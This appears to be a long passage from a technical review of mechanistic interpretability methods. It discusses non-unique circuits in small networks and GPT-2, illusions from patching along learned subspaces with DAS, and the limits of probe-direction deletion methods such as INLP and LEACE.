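*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, examines what makes these ties more or less common. The researchers trained small networks on Boolean tasks, using different network designs and training methods. Methods that encourage sparsity, by pushing many weights towards zero, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, although sparse networks might be expected to have fewer circuits to choose from. Wider hidden layers clearly increased the number of equivalent circuits, which agrees with the findings of Méloux and colleagues.

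Task complexity strongly predicted both the number of causal pathways and the redundancy of the circuits. As the task became simpler, the pathways were reduced to one while the circuits became more redundant. This fits the earlier finding that extra training tasks reduce the number of valid explanations. It also shows that more circuits don't necessarily mean more mechanisms.

An obvious remedy is to accept only the smallest circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates four of them with a network that XORs five signals, v1 to v5. Signals v2 and v3 always cancel, as do v4 and v5, so v1 alone gives the right output.

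In the circuit made of v1, v2 and v3, removing any one signal spoils the output if v2 and v3 are sometimes 1, so a search that removes one part at a time will stop there. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves the output intact. The circuit is therefore "locally" minimal but not "subset" minimal, since subset minimality requires that no group of parts can be removed. "Cardinal" minimality requires the fewest parts of any faithful circuit, and only v1 alone meets it in this example. The weakest notion, "quasi" minimality, requires only that the circuit have one part it cannot lose, so even the full set of five qualifies.

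ACDC, the automatic search that tests one connection at a time, could therefore stop at a circuit that still has removable parts. Counting parts doesn't always single out one circuit either. The LessWrong researchers found two perfect subcircuits with the same neurons and the same number of connections, arranged differently.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 with 96 edges in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for one good circuit and then for another as different from it as possible. Most of their work is on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed the ball to", the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom".

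Chen and colleagues looked for "sheaves", their term for circuits that still do the task when every connection, or edge, outside the circuit carries zero. Their search method, DiscoGP, gives each edge a number that determines whether it is kept. Training adjusts these numbers but not the model's weights. It rewards right answers and penalises both the number of edges kept and any choice that leaves the discarded edges able to do the task on their own. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing any of its edges.

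One pair of sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each just under 4% of the total. Both answered every example correctly. The edges outside each sheaf scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet the sheaves shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On the other benchmarks, which cover English grammar and Python documentation, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each sheaf was at least 91% accurate.

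Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Their figures imply about 32,500 candidate edges, from which two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The actual overlap is small but about twice that, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and found that 11 edges appeared in all 20 sheaves, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Twenty unrelated selections of about 930 edges each would almost never share a single edge, so this overlap suggests a common core, although Chen and colleagues read it as a sign that the searches weren't converging on one. When they ran those 11 edges alone, the network still got over 90% of the examples right.

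### Three edges that are hard to do without

They then searched the 11 edges for the smallest useful part. Three edges, with everything else set to zero, gave 86.7% accuracy. These edges form a single chain from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output.

The three edges look essential only when the search covers both of the task's sentence templates, which differ in the order of the names. On the mixed task, removing the edges from the sheaves already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that barred the edges found no sheaf above 80% accuracy. When the researchers searched on each template separately, they found sparse and accurate circuits without any of the three edges.

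Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact model. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they are right to conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, almost the same as cutting all three. This resembles the case of a head with a backup, where neither seems necessary until both are gone. The result is puzzling because the edges form a chain, so the first cut should already stop whatever passes along it. Something outside the three edges must help explain why the second cut does so much more damage, and further experiments could look for it.

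So there is strong evidence against one privileged set of edges, but weaker evidence against any shared core. Chen and colleagues go further and describe the different sheaves as alternatives that are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. High accuracy in a model with 96% of its edges set to zero doesn't establish that, because it shows what each set of edges can do alone, and the ordinary model never runs one set alone.

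Other search methods gave similar results. ACDC visits the heads within each layer in an arbitrary order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order, the resulting circuits used 608 different edges in total, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. Edge attribution patching produced different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

Their results with another method, Edge Pruning, are the most direct evidence on whether richer measurements help decide between competing explanations. They ran it with two goals. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%. Accuracy hardly differed, at 98.65% for the first goal and 96.95% for the second. On the Python task, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4%.

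The extra measurements may have ruled out circuits that produced the right name through the wrong mechanism. Chen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that matching all the probabilities forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, so the circuits only seem more alike. The disagreement is partly about what the circuit is meant to explain. A circuit that gets the probability of "the" badly wrong is incomplete as an explanation of the model's response to the sentence, but that error doesn't matter if the circuit is only meant to explain the choice between "Anna" and "Tom".

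### Many circuits, or many parts of one mechanism?

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. In the residual stream, the contributions of different components add up. As a model grows, the number of possible subsets of contributions rises so fast that some quite different subsets have almost the same total. If the full model scores the right answer well above the alternatives, such small differences don't change the answer.

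The proof assumes that the pruned model's scores stay close to the full model's and that the relevant parts respond roughly linearly. These assumptions, which Chen and colleagues consider mild, seem less mild for a sheaf that discards 96% of the edges.

Suppose a model has ten components that each add 1 to the score of the right name, and it answers correctly whenever the total is above zero. If any nine are set to zero, the model still gets every answer right. By the accuracy test, it therefore has ten perfect circuits that share no components. But the mechanism is the sum of all ten, so "component 1 is the mechanism" and "component 2 is the mechanism" are both false, as well as incompatible. Measuring the total instead of the answer reveals this, since the total is 10 for the full model and 1 for each circuit.

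Circuits like these become rival explanations only when someone presents one of them as the whole mechanism. Chen and colleagues advise against this and recommend treating each sheaf as one of many valid ways to carry out the task.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits compute different things on a copying task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using sets of words that varied in how common they were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, and the ones for rare words were larger, as though the models handled rare words differently from common ones.

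They then ran each circuit on the other sets of words. Edges that had appeared for only one set also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, a core shared across most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words gave no sign that the models represented the two kinds of words differently for this purpose.

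A negative result like that might come from weak tests, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried the same tests where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the trained models, and the tests detected a difference in those six. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, or a difference that appears only at particular word positions.

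Of the three verdicts from the last section, rivalry fits most of these cases. Someone who accepts just one of the 85 XOR circuits faces 84 others that pass the same test, but does not break the Leibnizian principle. But suppose a researcher ran the search on GPT-2 twice and concluded that the model had used one sheaf the first time and another the second. That distinction would be empty, because the model did exactly the same thing both times and only the random starting point of the search changed.

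Finer experiments justify choosing between some of the rival explanations. A swap decided between the two readings of h and k, and copying the environment favoured subcircuit 34. Ties can also disappear in a language model when researchers ask a narrower question. For example, He and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads at the last word from one prompt to another, looking for small sets of heads that were enough to change which name the model prefers. They required success on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs of prompts. In each of five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed, exactly one pair among the 144 heads met this standard. The original GPT-2 small had no such pair and needed three heads.

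This doesn't contradict the findings of Chen and colleagues, who chose among some 32,500 edges, let a circuit contain a thousand of them, and set the rest to zero. The study by He and colleagues chose among 144 heads, allowed only two, and left the rest of the model running. A pair of heads can be the only pair that carries the answer at the last word, even if many different sets of edges could deliver the answer to those heads. Whether the pair is unique also depends on the pass mark. When He and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, some of the five models needed a third head.

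## Two kinds of patch that disagree about where a feature is stored

In a circuit built from heads and edges, each component is a single unit. But a component's activation is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a feature may occupy only one direction in that space, so researchers also patch along single directions. In GPT-2, patching a whole feed-forward layer suggested that the layer plays no part in a task, while patching one direction inside the same layer suggested that it carries information the task depends on. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called the second result an interpretability illusion, and others have since disputed the label.

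### Patching along one direction

Suppose a researcher wants to patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v, written as a list of numbers with length 1. They measure how far each activation extends along v, then shift B's activation along v until it extends as far as A's:

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) × v

Here v·A means multiplying the lists v and A entry by entry and adding the results. The patch leaves everything at right angles to v as it was in B.

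Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (1, 0) on the Colosseum prompt and (−1, 0) on the Louvre prompt, and later layers read only the second number. The first number is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but nothing uses it, like the unread number b in the earlier example. The second number is 0 on both prompts, but it is dormant because later layers would respond if it changed.

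Copying the whole Colosseum activation into the Louvre run gives (1, 0), so later layers still receive 0. They also receive 0 if only one of the two numbers is copied. Patching along the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2, changes what they receive. The Colosseum activation has a component of 0.71 along v and the Louvre activation has −0.71, a difference of 1.41. Multiplying that difference by v gives (1, 1), and adding this to the Louvre activation gives (0, 1). Later layers now receive 1, which neither prompt produces by itself.

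The disconnected number determines the size of the patch, and the patch affects the output through the dormant number. For a direction at angle α to the first number's axis, the second number changes by 2 × cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mix always has the strongest effect when the dormant part does not vary.

They also built a three-number network in which such a patch looks exactly like a patch to the real mechanism. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Since the second number is always 0, the output equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

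| What we patch | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first two numbers, whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the third number and patching the mixed direction give the same output for every pair of inputs. The two procedures differ only in the hidden activations, and this difference is relevant to the explanation, unlike the unread number b. Patching the mixed direction makes the middle number 2, although without patching it is 0 for every input.

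### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name task from the last section. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model picks the right name. A few heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 sits between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

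They searched that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the model produce the output a proposed algorithm predicts. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name. For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream just after layer 8.

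The feed-forward layer is prone to this kind of illusion because it computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation disconnected. As a control, the researchers split the learned direction into the part that the compression discards and the part that it passes on, and patched along each separately. If the direction really carried the name order, patching along the part that is passed on should produce most of the effect.

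In the table, "lead lost" is the average fall in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name. "Flipped" is the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feed-forward: lead lost | Flipped | Residual stream: lead lost | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
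| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part passed on | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the discarded part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the discarded part eliminates most of the effect, even though patching that part alone does nothing. In the residual stream, removing the discarded part hardly changes the effect. Every part of the residual stream is read by something later in the network, so the researchers counted as "passed on" whatever three of the later heads read. They also found that the only heads that write name order to the residual-stream direction are the ones known to signal it.

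Two further checks make it less likely that the feed-forward result is a quirk of one direction. Patching 100 directions at once removed 62% of the model's lead, while patching their discarded and passed-on parts separately removed 17%. The researchers also trained a direction in a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the model's lead even more than the original direction did. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the patch's success there depends on the layer's position in the network.

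They found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. For 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction to make the model give one landmark's city for the other. Patching along the direction often worked, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the part of the direction that the layer passes on, or the whole feed-forward activation.

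ROME rewrites a fact by making a small change to one feed-forward layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely matched the ROME edit, but removing the intervention's disconnected part left it with almost no effect. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. That would explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

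### Is control enough?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They judge an explanation by whether it lets a researcher predict and control the model's behaviour, which they measure by interchange-intervention accuracy.

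By that standard, the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 is a poor explanation. Patching it flips 4.2% of answers, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment they got about 4%, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They conclude that the search failed to find anything in the feed-forward layer. They also warn that "lead lost" can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the lead is gone, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components contribute to the answer in most circuits. For example, patches to three components that each removed half the lead would together change the answer.

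The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so patching along it may only produce one particular answer. That makes the directions useless as evidence about how the model recalls facts in general, but it doesn't justify inferring where a fact is stored from a successful patch.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the control rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the input. Wu and colleagues split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a discarded part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part passed on, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the control seems to reject the right answer. But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues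 mention that the original code rescales the direction and say that this makes the loss larger, but rescaling gives exactly 5, with no loss.

This only partly supports the control. The output depends on only one direction of the three-number activation, so every direction that affects the output has the same passed-on part. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore also scores 5 and passes the control. It fails only if we treat the first two numbers as a separate component, because the part passed on is then the dormant number alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the boundaries between the model's components are meaningful, and they defend this with evidence that heads and feed-forward layers do different kinds of work.

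The three-number network also shows the weakness of using control as the standard, because its mixed direction controls the output perfectly through a pathway that never operates in an ordinary run. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether this can happen in language models. They took four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and added pathways designed to stay inactive on every benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore didn't change the models' answers on those prompts, but Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches relied on them.

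One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2, DAS changed the answer on about 90% of prompt pairs not seen in training, so the problem isn't just overfitting. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, GPT-2's own signal was stronger, and at most about 7% of successes came mainly through the planted pathways. That share was higher in the larger models.

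So a direction can give good control on new prompts even when the explanation attached to it is wrong. That may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answers. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that DAS and two other common methods all push activations outside the range of ordinary runs. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the change, but if it activates a hidden pathway, it can mislead researchers making claims about the model's natural mechanism.

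### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction removed 140.7% of the model's lead, while copying the entire activation removed 123.6%. This seems odd because the direction is only part of the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain this in *Whose Effect Is It?* and measure how often it happens.

In the two-number component, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes what later layers receive by +1, and patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −1. These effects add up to 0, which is the effect of copying both numbers. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation whenever the output responds roughly linearly. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite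 direction.

The whole need not be zero for this to happen. Suppose later layers add the two numbers together. Copying the whole Colosseum activation into the Louvre run then changes the sum by 2, but a patch along the best direction, 22.5 degrees from the first number's axis, changes it by 2.41. The remaining direction would change it by −0.41. If θ is the angle between the change in the activation and the direction that the output reads, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

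½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees, a single direction can have 1.21 times the effect of the whole. In the tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

Whether a learned direction reaches that maximum depends on the training loss. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the desired answer, so it favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises a patch for moving the output too little or too far. They trained directions with each loss from the same random starting directions, on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

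The experiments started at the last internal activation before the output. Copying all of it reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, so the correct effect size, T, is known. Training with cross-entropy produced an effect larger than T in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of task and model where some direction could clearly exceed T. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When the loss was squared error with T as the target, the median distance from T was only 3%. The network and the data were the same in both cases, so the loss must account for most of the excess.

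Deeper inside the network, a single activation usually carries only part of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of copying the whole activation at each location, in six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. When they instead trained DAS with squared error to match the whole activation's effect, the learned effects stayed close to it.

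One example uses a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 moved the output by 9% of T, but patching only the learned direction there moved it by 86%. Keeping the later attention patterns from the unpatched run reduced the 86% to 9%, so almost all of the direction patch's extra effect came from changing where later heads attend.

At 4,300 locations, DAS moved the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small (median 4% of T), but they have the same form as the disputed feed-forward result. A map of a network based only on learned directions would mark all these locations as carrying the feature.

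These results weaken published comparisons in which a larger effect counts as better localisation. On the benchmark CausalGym, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. But a larger effect than the whole activation's doesn't prove that a direction uses a dormant pathway, because the residual-stream direction that passed the other checks in GPT-2 also has one. The feed-forward direction is more suspicious because copying the whole layer moves the output slightly the wrong way, which leaves the direction's entire effect unexplained.

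### Which measurement separates the explanations?

The two patches to GPT-2's feed-forward layer can have different explanations because their effects were distinguishable. One increased the model's lead by 8%, and the other removed 46.7% of it. Copying the whole activation puts the layer in a state it reaches on another prompt, whereas patching the learned direction puts it in a new state. The results conflict only if we treat both as direct evidence of what the layer does in an ordinary run.

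A researcher can settle that question by measuring the layer's output without the patch. Makelov and colleagues measured how far the layer's output extends along the direction that later heads use to choose between names. In ordinary runs, this measurement depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, and the effect was reversed. This is good evidence that the patch created most of the signal.

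Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, though worth taking seriously, that the layer carries the name order in two directions whose effects cancel. Such exact cancellation would be surprising, and their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain a similar pair of directions.

Part of this disagreement is only about how to describe the same activation. In the two-number component, we can describe the activation (1, 0) as a disconnected 1 and a dormant 0, or as the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), whose effects on later layers cancel.

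Only the description changes here, as with the renamed gates in the XOR network, so these accounts are the same explanation. The claim about cancellation adds something only if the two directions can change independently, for instance if some ordinary input changes one without the other. The dormant number would then vary, and a researcher could look for inputs that change it.

Researchers also need a test for models in which nobody has traced the later heads. Liu and Chen found that checking whether the patched activation looks unusual does not work. On the pronoun task, patched activations tended to be closer to ordinary ones, by two common measures of distance, when the patch succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely.

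Their alternative test reruns the patched model while keeping each later feed-forward neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. Given one genuine success and one that relied on a planted pathway, the test ranked the second as more suspicious 82–100% of the time for three kinds of pathway. It did much worse on the fourth kind, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. In the three larger models, the figure for this kind fell to 39–70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

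In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard patching methods. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of its successes on verb agreement, though they treat these only as candidates. The low figure for standard methods is compatible with the thousands of suspicious locations that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because the effects at those locations were mostly too small to change an answer, and about three quarters of their total went through attention, which the test on feed-forward neurons doesn't cover. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't establish whether any ordinary input can activate the same routes. If one does, an explanation of the network's behaviour on that input would have to include them.

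## A property that can still be read after its direction is deleted

Patching along a learned direction can create a signal that no ordinary run contains, while deleting one can leave behind the signal the researcher meant to remove.

The usual experiment starts with a linear probe for some property. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction w. The researcher removes each activation's component along that direction and lets the rest of the network run:

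h' = h − (h·w) × w

If deleting a property sharply lowers accuracy on the task, researchers conclude that the network needs the property. If accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the property is readable but unused. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) draw both kinds of conclusion in *Amnesic Probing*.

This only works if the deletion removes the property. Jiang (2026) checked whether it did in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the activations left after the deletion.

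### A new probe finds the property again

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each step), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each activation had 128 numbers. In the parity task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and outputs how many are still open. In the third task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged. Jiang used probes to look for the same quantity that the network had to output.

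On Dyck, a probe on the transformer's first layer was perfectly accurate before the deletion, and so was a new probe after it. On parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Jiang trained four networks for each combination of task and design, and in 58 of the 60 the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. A probe for a property with more than two values has several directions, and deleting all of them didn't prevent a new probe from recovering the property either.

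Deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third on Dyck, but by between 0 and 4.9% on parity and the reordering task. By the usual reasoning, the Dyck networks rely on bracket depth, but the parity networks hardly rely on parity, even though they output it.

### One bit in two numbers

Jiang explains the result with an activation (y, y) that stores one bit twice. If the probe uses only the first number, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the bit from the second number. The deletion makes a network fail if it depends on the first number but doesn't affect one that depends on the second.

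Deleting the direction of a probe that weighted both numbers equally would have removed both copies at once, so this example needs a probe with unequal weights. Such probes are easy to get. Jiang's procedure, for instance, rescales every coordinate to the same spread before fitting the probe and then converts the weights back, which gives more weight to coordinates that vary little.

Suppose the activation is (y, 3y), where y is +1 or −1. After rescaling, the two numbers are identical, so the probe gives them equal weight. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides the second by 3, so the probe's direction is (3, 1)/√10. The table shows what happens when y is +1 and the network outputs the sign of one of the numbers.

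| Direction deleted | Activation | New probe | Network using the first number | Network using the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | perfect | right | right |
| The probe's, (3, 1)/√10 | (−0.8, 2.4) | perfect | wrong | right |
| (1, 3)/√10 | (0, 0) | chance | no signal | no signal |

When y is −1, all the signs reverse and the results are the same. Deleting the probe's direction therefore makes the first network wrong every time and leaves the second right every time, although the bit is equally readable in both. The large drop in the first network shows that it responds to something along the deleted direction, but not that it has lost access to the bit, which is still there with its sign reversed. The absence of a drop in the second network doesn't show that it ignores the bit, which it still uses.

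In the last row, deleting a single direction removes the bit completely. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under any of the usual training losses, no linear probe can do better than ignoring the activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Here the averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so we need to delete the direction of the line that joins them. For a yes-or-no property, deleting one direction is always enough if it is the right one. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

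If a new probe can still recover a yes-or-no property after the first probe's direction is deleted, that direction may not have been the one that separates the average "yes" and "no" activations. The network need not have stored the property many times.

Networks do store some properties redundantly, though. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split the activations of the language model BERT in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's grammatical place in its sentence. In a version trained to answer questions, the halves gave 2.7 and 2.8 units of information, and the whole gave only 2.8. They had warned that a probe might read one copy while the model used the other, so that changing the probe's copy would have no effect. To prevent this, they hid a random part of the activation at each step of the probe's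 training, which forced the probe to learn from every copy. With these probes, they found that some models used grammatical information where ordinary probes had suggested they didn't.

### Deleting until nothing is left to read

Jiang's remedy is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word representations. It works as follows:

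1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction, or all its directions if it has several.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing.

To test a network, the researcher deletes all the collected directions together while the model runs. They compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions, because removing a large part of any activation can do damage.

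The method removes only what a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors with a strong male or female association, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear classifier still got 85.0% right.

Jiang ran INLP at the first layer where each property became readable, removing at most 100 directions. "Accuracy lost" in the table is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

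| Task and network | New probe afterwards (chance) | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Reordering, Mamba-2 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Reordering, LSTM | 56.1% (16.7%) | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Dyck, transformer | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

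On parity and the reordering task, nine of the ten combinations lost between 78% and 98%, whereas deleting one direction had caused almost no loss. Jiang concludes that these networks do rely on the readable representations.

The evidence is uneven, however. INLP finished within 100 directions for all four networks in only three of the 15 combinations. The LSTM on parity lost nearly all its accuracy, but a new probe could still read the parity 85.9% of the time. By Jiang's refitting check, the property was still there, so this large drop is as ambiguous as the ones from deleting a single direction. On Dyck, 100 directions is most of the layer, and deleting random ones also did severe damage, so Jiang also compared the effects of deleting 32. The transformer then lost 83%, against 4% for random directions, but its bracket depth must have been at least as readable as it was after deleting 100.

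The Mamba-2 results are cleaner but less surprising than they look. They come from the last layer, which is followed only by a rescaling step and the output head, which reads the same quantity linearly. If no linear probe can find the parity there, the output head will usually fail too. This corrects the misleading zeros but gives little evidence about how the earlier layers compute parity.

Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on parity. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while deleting random directions eliminated at most 2.4%. Across both models and two tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. Jiang treats the losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete removal, but that holds only if INLP removed nothing else that the models needed.

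### What else the deletion removes

INLP often removes other information too. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT in which INLP deleted 360 dimensions to remove word classes such as noun and verb, while LEACE deleted 17. The deletion had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so where word class seemed to matter most depended on the method.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how much this affects the conclusions. They tested BERT on reproducing a word in its input, which it normally does 94.1% of the time. The table gives its accuracy after each deletion, with the effect of deleting an equal number of random directions in brackets.

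| Property removed | INLP (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed word class | 14.6% (4.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad word class | 73.0% (90.2%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

BERT seems to lose 85 points when INLP removes grammatical role, but only 7 when LEACE does. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so INLP's drops for those two are not evidence that BERT needs them. LEACE did more damage than removing random directions for all three.

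Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used a second control, introduced by Elazar and colleagues. They gave the damaged model the true labels and retrained its final step. If the missing property caused the damage, performance should recover. It rose to about 97% after LEACE for every property, but only to 87% after INLP removed grammatical role. This control wouldn't help with Jiang's parity networks, because the restored label would be the answer.

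*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores deletions on completeness (how thoroughly they remove the property) and selectivity (how well they preserve everything else). Deleting nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete. Deleting one badly chosen direction is similarly incomplete, while INLP is more complete but less selective. LEACE does better on both measures, but only for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that non-linear probes may still recover the property.

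Later layers of the network may also recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. A new probe at the layer of the deletion would miss this. To prevent recovery, *LEACE* removed word class at every layer in turn, fitting each deletion to the activations left by the earlier ones. The prediction error of the language model LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. This is much better evidence that a model uses a readable property, because no linear probe could read the property at any layer after the deletions and the control did not raise the error.

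### Do models use information about whether they are right?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used a deletion to argue that whether a language model will answer correctly can be read from its activations but is largely unused by the model. They gave models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and trained linear probes on the activations to predict which answers would be correct. Probes trained on one model and tested on another were right 66% of the time on average. Shuffling the labels gave 55%, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the signal was weak.

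They then took the main directions from the probe's weights, deleted them and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, but with so few problems, a single changed answer would move one model's rate by 20 points. They repeated the test on eight models, using the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it to produce their answers.

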